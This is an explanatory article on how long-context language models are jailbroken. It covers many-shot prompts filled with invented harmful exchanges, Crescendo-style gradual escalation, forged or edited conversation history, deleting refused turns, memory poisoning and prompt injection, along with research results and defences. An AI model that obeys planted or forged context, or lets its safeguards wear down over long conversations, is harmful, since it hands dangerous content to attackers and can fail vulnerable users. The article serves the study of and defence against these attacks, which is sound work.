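# Planted context and information flooding as jailbreak methods in long-context language models

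## Context windows, refusals and stored memory

Planted context and information flooding are two ways to bypass a language model's safety training. Developers train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, for example for help making weapons. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, based on all the text already in its context. Planting means putting text into the earlier context, or into notes that the system stores, so that later output serves a harmful goal. Flooding means adding a large volume of text, which can be entirely harmless, to weaken the model's safety behaviour. Many-shot jailbreaking does both by filling a prompt with invented harmful exchanges. Both methods depend on how much text a model can process, which was fairly little until 2023.

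### Tokens, windows and sessions

Models read and write text in units called tokens. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* puts 1,000 tokens at roughly 750 words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text the model was trained on.

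At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By July, Claude 2 had a window of 100,000. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first to reach a million, in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 reached 10 million a year later, according to *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023. Not every developer kept up that pace. In November 2026, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* still listed one million tokens for the company's newest chat models.

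A model with a large context window may not use all of it well. Epoch AI also estimated the input length up to which each model keeps 80% accuracy on two long-context tests. That length was about 460 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, and close to 880,000 for a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect of flooding a model with 100,000 tokens may therefore depend a good deal on the model, even if the text fits easily in every model's window.

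A session is one continuous conversation or task whose earlier text stays in the model's context. The model has no other access to earlier turns, so each new turn sends the whole conversation through it again with the latest message added at the end. When a session nears the context limit, many products replace the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

### Who writes the context

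The user's words are often a small part of what the model reads. The system prompt comes before them and contains instructions from the operator, the company or person running the product. IBM's *What is a context window?* notes that these instructions are often hidden from the user. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes from a simulated session with Claude Code, a programming assistant. The model's context holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything, including 4,200 for the system prompt and 680 for the assistant's notes from earlier sessions. The rest is project instructions and other startup material. The user's first message, a request to fix a bug, adds 45 tokens. The assistant then opens four files, which add 6,900 more.

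Claude Code is an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or email. Agents take in far more outside text than chat models do, so more people can get text in front of an agent.

| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | Who else might plant text there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | Someone who has broken into the operator's systems |
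| User's messages | The user | Someone whose text the user pastes in |
| Earlier replies | The model | A user with programming access, who can often supply invented replies |
| Web pages, files, emails, tool results | Almost anyone | Whoever controls the source |
| Stored notes | The model or its memory software | Anyone whose text reached an earlier session |

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a review called *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, assume much the same for their main type of attacker, who controls user input and outside content but cannot touch the system prompt, the model's weights or the infrastructure. (Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold whatever the model has learned.)

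All of these parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where the operator's text stops and the user's begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more authority than a sentence on a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns how to treat them through training. Nothing in the basic design prevents an instruction in a document from affecting the output as a user's instruction would.

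### Refusal as a habit

Refusal is learned in the same sense. Safety training changes the weights so that, after a harmful request, the beginning of a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The model itself has no separate step that inspects each request and allows or blocks it. Other content in the context also affects which continuation is likely, and can make a refusal less likely.

In-context learning is when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context, without any change to its weights. A model given a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will probably supply the French. Each example with its answer is called a shot. In-context learning is a large part of what makes language models useful, but it works on bad patterns too, which is a fairly direct reason why planted text might work. It is less obvious why a large amount of harmless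 text would weaken refusals.

Some products add a separate filter around the model. Anthropic described classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model, and other companies run a second, smaller model that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content. Most academic experiments test the model without these filters. An attack that succeeds in such an experiment may fail against the finished product, so the results reflect the model's trained behavior rather than the risk to a company's customers.

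### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is the user, who might, for example, spend twenty messages steering a chatbot towards a recipe for a poison. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in outside material such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is usually the victim. For example, a shop might put a hidden line on its website telling shopping agents to recommend its products. An injected instruction like this doesn't have to break any safety rule about dangerous content.

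Mia and colleagues instead draw the boundary by outcome, counting a prompt injection as a jailbreak when it gets past an explicit safety policy and leaving it out of their review when it merely redirects an authorised task. Both conventions are reasonable, but they sort the same incident differently, which matters when comparing counts of "jailbreaks" between papers. Sorting by attacker usefully shows whom a defence has to distrust. The operator must be wary of the user in a jailbreak, but in an injection the operator is protecting the user from somebody else and can ask the user to confirm a suspicious action.

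### Persistent memory

Closing a session used to remove anything planted in it. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, current models keep little memory of their own across separate interactions. Many assistants make up for this with persistent memory, notes that the assistant stores in one session and reads in later ones.

Such a memory works in three steps. In the write step, the model or the software around it saves something from the current session, such as the user's vegetarian diet or the command that runs a project's tests. In the retrieval step, software copies saved notes into the context of a later session. Some systems search for the notes most relevant to the current request, while Claude Code always loads the start of its notes file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. In the use step, the model answers or acts with the notes in its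 context, where they are more text in the sequence, with little to show where they originally came from.

Memory poisoning means getting a false or hostile entry written into persistent memory. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the entry takes effect, which might be weeks later in an unrelated conversation. But the entry must be saved, retrieved and then acted on. If a hypothetical system saves 80% of hostile entries, later retrieves half of those, and the model acts on half of what is retrieved, the attack works 20% of the time. Measuring only the write step would give a success rate of 80%. Mia and colleagues similarly note that the success of one published memory attack depends on the planted entry being retrieved later.

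Compaction raises a similar problem inside a single session. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary keeps the user's requests, the key technical points and the pending tasks, and drops the full tool output. The system prompt and stored notes then reload from their originals. A hostile instruction in a web page might disappear at this step, or it might survive in the summary but no longer look like it came from a web page.

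### Two measures of success

Experiments in this field usually measure one of two rates. The non-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer that a person or, more often, another model judges harmful and usable. The two rates are often close when prompts are short and the model is capable, but in long contexts they can move in opposite directions.

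Suppose researchers send a model the same 100 harmful requests twice, once on their own and once after long padding, which is filler text added to lengthen the context in a controlled way. The figures here are invented.

| Invented example | Short prompt | Padded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful and usable answers | 18 | 10 |
| Useless answers (off topic, wrong or garbled) | 2 | 40 |
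| Non-refusal rate | 20% | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 18% | 10% |

The padding has plainly weakened the habit of refusing. It has also made the model worse at answering anything, so fewer dangerous answers come out. The relation is simple:

attack success rate = non-refusal rate × share of non-refusals that are harmful and usable

In the example, that last share falls from 90% to 20%, which more than cancels the rise in non-refusals. Reporting only the non-refusal rate would suggest a serious vulnerability, while reporting only attack success might make long contexts look safer. The low attack success rate is also weak evidence of safety, because it depends on the model's confusion. A better model whose refusals fell by the same amount, but whose answers stayed 90% usable, would have an attack success rate of 45%.

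Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory use or tool use can be unsafe even when the attack success rate measured on its final replies is low. For example, an agent may refuse a task in its final reply after already sending the email the task called for.

### Lost in the middle

How accurately a model uses a long input depends partly on where the important text is. The standard demonstration is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 2,655 real search questions, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages on similar topics. Exactly one passage in each set contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. With 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 75.8% right when the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It got 56.1% with no passages, slightly better than when the answer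 came tenth.

The size of the dip varied even within that study. Claude-1.3 fell only from 59.9% to 56.8% before returning to 60.1%. Results from newer tests vary further. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests running to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the question itself, which is closer to the case of a request buried in a flood of other text. They placed school mathematics problems at the end or in the middle of a long context and tested nine models, with 50 problems in each condition. With 64,000 tokens of other solved problems as filler, moving the problem from the end to the middle reduced accuracy from 94% to zero for Qwen 2.5-7B and from 96% to 8% for MiMo-v2-Flash,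 while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nothing. Three of the four newer models stayed within 6 points of their end-position score. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end. This suggests that in at least some of these failures, the models solved the wrong problem rather than being unable to find the text.

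*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the weakness is unavoidable, offering a mathematical proof that deep transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, have it before any training. The flat results of DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that training can still remove most of the visible effect, at least on this task and at these lengths. Text in the middle can do harm even where the weakness remains, because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) notes, models may still use material that they find hard to use.

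The evidence is mixed on whether refusals follow the same curve, with harmful material getting past most easily in the middle of the input. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and spread them through long inputs. The position of the fragments had little effect on safe behaviour. *LongGuard* (2026) tested separate safety classifiers and found that many did worst on harmful material in the middle, and that the gap generally widened as inputs grew, up to a point. Two of the classifiers still performed well on long inputs, while two others failed almost completely at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, wherever the harmful text was.

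## Filling a prompt with harmful examples, 2023–2024

The simplest way to plant context is to write a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant answers harmful questions. In-context learning then makes another harmful answer more likely. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), an early classification of jailbreaks, calls this "few-shot hacking". Most context windows at the time had room for only a few examples. By April 2024, Anthropic's researchers could fit in hundreds, and they measured how the effect grew with the number of examples.

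### The first few-example studies

Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested the idea on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They picked five harmful requests at random, paired each with a harmful answer, and put one to five of these pairs before each of 100 other harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from zero with no examples to 10% with one, 18% with three and 44% with five.

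The answers in the examples had to be complete. When the researchers cut each one down to an agreeable opening sentence, Vicuna copied the opening and then stopped.

The examples were also hard to filter out because they were ordinary prose. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text let every few-example prompt through. The same filter completely stopped a rival attack that adds a computer-generated string of near-gibberish to the request, which had succeeded up to 99% of the time on the same model without the filter.

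A later version of the paper extended the test to 20 examples and to GPT-4. On AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 was zero with one example, 1% with five, 46% with 10 and 81% with 20, so a test that stopped at five would have made GPT-4 look safe. The researchers couldn't test the open models with as many examples because 10 or 15 filled the models' context windows of about 4,000 tokens.

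Wei and colleagues also tried the reverse, placing one or two examples of a refusal at the start of the conversation. Two refusals cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 8% to 1% when the prompt contained one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when it contained ten. The balance of examples seemed to matter, and an attacker with a larger context window could add many more harmful ones.

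### Hundreds of examples

In Anthropic's paper, whose first author is Cem Anil, the researchers filled prompts with invented exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant helps, and ended each prompt with the real request. They generated the exchanges with an internal model that had not been trained to refuse, shuffled them, and sent up to 256 in a single query. The basic attack needed API access, since chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented replies.

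Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0 and measured three kinds of behaviour. The most serious was answering harmful requests, which the researchers divided into four categories. They also asked the model yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and checked whether it would insult a user who had asked something harmless. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

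| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Anthropic saw no plateau in the rate of harmful replies, although the rate for discrimination barely rose after 128 examples. Much shorter prompts worked for insults, with about 8 examples enough to get an insulting reply half the time and 256 enough to get one more than 90% of the time.

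The researchers used Claude 2.0 itself to classify answers to the harmful requests as refusals or potentially harmful responses. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers. The classifications did not measure whether an answer would be useful to a criminal, so the figures in the table are closer to non-refusal rates than to attack success rates.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. This time GPT-4 judged whether each answer carried out the harmful task or clearly attempted it. With 128 examples, the success rate on Claude 2.0 was 31%. The best attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model reached 2%.

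There is less evidence about other companies' models. Anthropic compared models from different developers only on the personality questions, where GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the harmful answer almost every time once the prompt held more than about 128 examples. Answering yes to a question about psychopathy doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so this is weak evidence about how the models respond to dangerous requests. Wei and colleagues' GPT-4 results are more informative about such requests.

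The examples didn't have to cover the same subject as the final request. For requests about deception, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone did not work. In most categories, a mismatch made the attack less effective, but adding examples still helped. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have the kind of answer they want. Studies in 2025 found that even harmless examples can weaken refusals.

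### The power law

Success rates are a poor measure of the effect of a few examples. In the table above, they barely change between one example and eight. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer written in advance. This probability can rise a great deal while the model still refuses every time.

The researchers recorded the probability of a harmful answer as a negative log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. An answer with a probability of 100% scores 0, one with 10% scores 2.3, and one with 1% scores 4.6. Lower scores mean a more successful attack. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so answers of several sentences scored in the hundreds. The score can't be converted directly into a success rate, because many other wordings of the answer would be just as harmful.

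Averaged over many requests, the score fell along a predictable curve:

negative log-probability of the harmful answer = C × n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve. With one example the score is C + K, so a larger C means that the harmful answer starts out less likely.
- α (alpha) sets how quickly the examples take effect. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the first term. If α is zero, extra examples do nothing.
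- K is the level that the score approaches as the number of examples grows. A high K would keep the harmful answer unlikely at any length.

This kind of relation is called a power law. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so the researchers call C the intercept and α the slope. The formula fails at zero examples, where it gives an infinite score. A modified version in Anthropic's appendix avoids this problem and fitted small numbers of examples better on the psychopathy questions.

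C and α have very different effects on the number of examples an attacker needs. Suppose that K is zero and that an attack works once the score falls to 1. If C is 10 and α is 0.5, the attacker needs 100 examples, because 10 divided by the square root of 100 is 1. If training doubles C to 20, the attacker needs 400 examples, four times as many, because 20 divided by the square root of 400 is also 1.

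| Invented example | C | α | Examples needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 34,000 |
| Training doubles C | 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 137,000 |
| Training halves α instead | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 3.4 million |

The last column assumes about 340 tokens per example, roughly the average in Anthropic's longest prompts. Doubling C would have made this hypothetical attack too long for Claude 2's 100,000-token window, but it would fit easily in a million-token window. Halving α would make it too long for both. If training raised K above 1, no number of examples would be enough.

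When K is zero, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), so an increase in C raises that number more when α is small. If α is 0.25, for example, doubling C multiplies it by 16.

### Why harmless tasks follow the same curve

Models also do better on many harmless tasks when given more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) found significant gains across a wide variety of tasks when they increased the number of examples from a few to hundreds or thousands. Anthropic tested the model underlying Claude 2.0, before it was fine-tuned as an assistant, on six sets of harmless questions on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-probability of the target answers again followed a power law in the number of examples.

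A rough explanation is that the model estimates the task from samples. Each example gives some evidence about what sort of answer comes next, but its particular subject and wording add noise. Anthropic analysed a simplified model in which one component averages the evidence from all the examples and the rest of the network uses the average to write an answer.

As the number of examples n grows, the average approaches its long-run value, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Over many prompts, though, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, and the remaining effect on the expected success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of one. The argument holds whether or not the examples are harmful.

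Anthropic left it to later work to check whether real models operate this way. A shared curve is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce power laws. But if the mechanism is the same, training that stops a model from learning from harmful examples might also make it worse at learning from useful ones.

The same reasoning suggests that larger models, which are often better at learning from examples, would be easier to attack. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models did have a higher α and needed fewer examples. But the paper's appendix reports that for an older family of models on two harmless tasks, model size changed only the constant in the best-fitting formula, not α. That formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size may depend on the task.

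### What training changed

Anthropic first measured how the curve changed during the ordinary training that turns a language model into an assistant. The two main parts of this training are supervised training and reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce good answers that someone has written or selected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely.

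Both raised C and neither lowered α. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer after one example, but each further example helped the attacker as much as before. (A figure caption in the paper has the intercept falling, which contradicts the text and the caption's own statement that harmful answers became less likely.)

The researchers then trained on the attack itself. For supervised training, they built prompts with up to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, and always paired them with a harmless final answer. On test prompts with up to 30 examples, C rose again and α stayed about the same. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. The results were similar, and they saw no significant shift in K with either method.

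After training, an attacker needed more examples, but the researchers expected that enough of them would still work. Anthropic accepted that a higher C might be enough for a product with a limited context window. Its main worry was that attackers can combine methods. Adding a second, unrelated jailbreak to the many-shot prompt lowered C again, and on HarmBench these combinations raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

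The claim about all lengths is an extrapolation from targeted tests that stopped at 30 examples. Anthropic also did not try training on attacks with more than ten examples, which later turned out to matter.

### Changing or screening the prompt

Shortening the context window is the surest defence, but users then lose the benefits of a long one. Anthropic had more success with screening and modifying prompts. The paper gives figures for two kinds of modification, both tested on Claude 2.0 against attacks with up to 205 examples.

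Anthropic tested the refusal defence of Wei and colleagues by placing 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack, which lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding more refusals might help against longer attacks, but Anthropic considered it impractical to keep adjusting the defence to the size of the attack. The position of the refusals may also matter, since *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding a single safe example at the end.

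The other method put a warning before the prompt and a reminder after it. The warning told the model that the question might be an attempt to trick it and that it was free to refuse. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 2% and stayed low at every attack length tested.

Anthropic's paper describes the 61% as the rate for deception in one place and as the rate for all four categories in another. The second description is more likely to be correct, because in the earlier table the four categories average 59% at 205 examples, while deception alone is at 73%.

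A drop to 2% is large, but Anthropic had not yet measured how often the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests. It also reported no test against an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows about the warning tries to get around it. Anthropic gave no separate figure for screening out many-shot prompts, and said only that it had put mitigations in place on its own systems and had briefed other developers before publishing.

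A filter could screen for the repeated labels that mark who is speaking in the invented conversation. Anthropic used the insult questions to test how well the attack worked with different labels. Changing the labels shifted C but left α nearly the same, and if anything made the attack more effective. The researchers suggested that this was because the unfamiliar format was further from the model's safety training data. In the model's internal activity, even unrelated words used as labels came to resemble the normal ones after a few exchanges.

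### Later replications

All five models in Anthropic's study date from 2023, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages don't show how often the attack would work on a current product. The shape of the curve and how training changes it might still carry over.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The replication isn't fully independent, since Panickssery was also an author of Anthropic's paper. But the two studies got different results from training. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of them ordinary exchanges and others many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. The curve became much flatter, and on some sets of questions it stopped falling. Attacks with 48 examples, which had been highly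 effective on the original model, almost never worked on the tuned one.

The length of the training prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 49 examples of harmful answers, or 65 of insults, and tested with no more than 48, so they never tested their tuned model on an attack longer than those in its training.

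On one set of harmful questions, the tuned model's curve was also still falling. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers would begin to appear at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window in their experiments. For those questions, the training may have delayed the attack much as Anthropic described, though by a larger margin. The tuned model could still learn from harmless examples, which counts against the concern that this ability can't be separated from learning from harmful ones.

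The two studies' results on labels are compatible, although these too seem at first to conflict. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated a host that strips the genuine role markers from users' input, so that an attacker has to use imitations. Even without extra training, this flattened the curve on three sets of harmful questions. It did not change the slope for insults, the only behaviour on which Anthropic had tested changed labels.

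*PANDAS* (2025) tested five open models released after Anthropic's paper and found that more examples did not always raise the success rate, possibly because some developers had trained against attacks of particular lengths. It concentrated on models with around 8 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which are far smaller than the largest commercial systems. If larger models do learn faster from examples, tests on small ones could understate how well the attack works on a large model with the same safety training.

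## Building a harmful goal over many turns, 2024–2025

A many-shot prompt contains a made-up conversation. An attacker can also hold a real conversation over several turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply the model writes itself. These replies stay in the context and shape later ones, so the attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless.

### Gradual escalation

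*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. The three Microsoft researchers opened with a general question related to the harmful subject and moved towards it in small steps, basing each new message on the model's own replies. They compared this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

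By the last turn, the model has already written several passages on the subject and in effect treats it as acceptable. The final request may be only a few words asking for a change to the previous reply. A filter that checks only that message finds nothing harmful, because the message's meaning depends on the text it refers to. A filter on the model's replies is more likely to catch the harmful content. In the researchers' manual tests of Google's Gemini Pro, an output filter intervened on two of ten tasks after the model had complied.

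A small experiment on Llama 2 70B measured how much earlier turns affect compliance. The conversation had two background questions followed by a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The researchers recorded the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", which for this model usually meant that it would comply.

| What the model received | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| Second question alone | 36.2% |
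| Second question after the first | 99.99% |
| Final request after the second question only | 17.3% |
| Final request after both questions | 99.9% |
| Final request after both questions, but naming the word | Under 1% |

In the last two rows, the user asks for the same thing in conversations of almost the same length. The model complied when the user referred to the model's earlier text and refused when the user named the word.

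The researchers then cut the model's last reply to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose as sentences were added, except when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% without the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the passage as a whole. However, the experiment covered only one mild task on one 2023 model, and a reply that opens with "Sure" counts towards a non-refusal rate, not an attack success rate.

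### Human attackers

Skilled people can steer a conversation toward a harmful goal without special software. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with four defences. The testers used an ordinary chat interface to attempt 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and an attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both confirmed it.

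The testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial defence whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. On the three open defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. About 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn.

These results show that a low success rate for automated single-message attacks is poor evidence of safety. Mia and colleagues similarly concluded from tests on two small models that reliably refusing plain harmful requests doesn't make a model resistant to jailbreaks. The human study is less informative about the effect of using multiple turns, because the testers also had more freedom to improvise than the software did, and no group of testers was limited to a single message.

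### Testing the attacks on equal terms

Russinovich and colleagues also automated Crescendo, using GPT-4 as both the attacker and the judge. They gave the software ten attempts at each of 50 AdvBench tasks and capped each conversation at ten rounds. Against GPT-4, an average of 56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded on 98% of the tasks.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how much such results depend on the test. They ran Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. One of these, ActorBreaker (formerly ActorAttack), plans its questions around people or things connected with the harmful subject.

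The researchers first ran each attack with its original settings and its own judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges per request. They then allowed at most ten exchanges and no restarts, and counted a success only if three automated judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original test | GPT-4o, stricter test | GPT-5, original test | GPT-5, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
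| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success came from a lenient judge. Requiring all three judges to agree cut its success rate on GPT-4o to 17.6%, even with the larger budget. ActorBreaker depended more on having many tries. Its success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% when the researchers limited the budget but kept its own judge. Crescendo had the lowest original score of the five on GPT-5 but came second in the stricter test.

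The researchers also swapped components between the attacks and found that the one that writes the messages mattered most. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance and revise them if they fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first approach may make better use of the model's replies. That would fit the swearing experiment, although the attacks also differ in other ways.

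The benchmark also covers 21 models, including several from late 2025. For this comparison the researchers used a single judge and built a new attack, CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying.

| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
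| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

Newer models were not always safer, and the models' ranking depended on the attack. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, X-Teaming succeeded on one of the 159 requests, while Crescendo succeeded on 34, so testing with X-Teaming alone would have made the model seem almost immune. The figures for commercial models may also reflect the companies' external filters as well as the models' training. The CrescendoX column comes from the attack's inventors and is not an independent evaluation.

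There is less direct evidence for later models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. All three resisted most attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts, while fixed disguises of the request almost never worked. A newer version was not always more robust than the one before it. These results don't establish how well gradual escalation works on these models, because an adaptive attack can rewrite a single message many times without holding a conversation.

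### Invented and edited history

An attacker with API access can skip the persuasion and submit a forged conversation in which the model has already agreed to help. Many-shot prompts contain up to hundreds of separate forged exchanges. A forged history can also be a few connected turns on one subject, as in earlier work cited by Russinovich and colleagues.

The model continues as if it had already agreed to the request, because it has no separate record of what it wrote and a forged reply in the right format looks like a real one. A filter that checks only the newest message might miss the attack, since that message can be a simple request to continue. Even a filter that reads the whole conversation could miss it if it treats the assistant's replies as genuine and checks only the user's messages. A service can prevent this kind of forgery by keeping the conversation on its own servers and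 accepting only new messages from the user.

The testers in Li and colleagues' study achieved high success rates without being able to edit the model's replies or supply the opening words of a new one.

Deleting part of a conversation takes less access than forging it. When a model refused a question, the automated version of Crescendo removed the question and the refusal from the model's history and tried another wording, up to ten times per conversation. In the manual tests, the researchers did much the same with the edit button in ChatGPT and Gemini.

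Deleting refused exchanges from the conversation probably helps the attacker, since Wei and colleagues had found that sample refusals in the context made further refusals more likely. It can also make the attack look smoother in the final log than it was. A service that keeps the deleted messages could notice a user who rewords the same refused question ten times, even if each wording looks innocent.

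### Building on an earlier answer

A harmful answer also becomes context for whatever the user asks next. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used four existing single-message attacks to get harmful answers from 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet. They then asked 11 general follow-up questions about each answer.

On average, 53% to 65% of the follow-ups got a harmful answer, depending on which attack opened the conversation. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the range was 10% to 18%. Claude 3 Sonnet was also the judge, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human labels on 100 examples (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

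In this case the model treats the earlier answer as legitimate material to explain. Many of the follow-ups were harmless by themselves, such as a question about how one step of a plan affects the next. A filter could not identify the subject of such a question without processing the plan as well.

The researchers asked these follow-ups only after a first attack had succeeded, so the rates come only from questions on which each model had already failed once. They measure how much more an attacker can extract after that first success, but provide little information about how often first attacks succeed.

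Yang and colleagues also followed the first attack with unrelated harmful questions, whether or not that attack had worked. The models answered between 20% and 29% of these on average. The share of questions that had failed as an opening attack but got an answer as a plain follow-up to something else averaged between 9% and 12%.

This might mean that one harmful exchange makes a model more likely to answer harmful questions in general, but repeated attempts alone could explain some of the gain. The experiment used 320 opening questions and 3,200 unrelated follow-ups. If the researchers drew the follow-ups evenly from the same 320 questions, they tried each question about ten times as a follow-up and once as an opener.

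In Echo Chamber, which the security company NeuralTrust described in 2025, the attacker first gets the model to write mild, suggestive text, then asks it to expand on what it wrote. The model again treats its earlier text as acceptable, and the attacker's later messages don't need to state the harmful goal.

### Weakening without an attacker

Safeguards can also fail in a long conversation when nobody is trying to defeat them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

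OpenAI gave no failure rate and no length at which the problem begins. It also didn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. A long conversation with someone in distress might weaken the model's safeguards because of its length alone, or because the model has spent many turns agreeing with the user.

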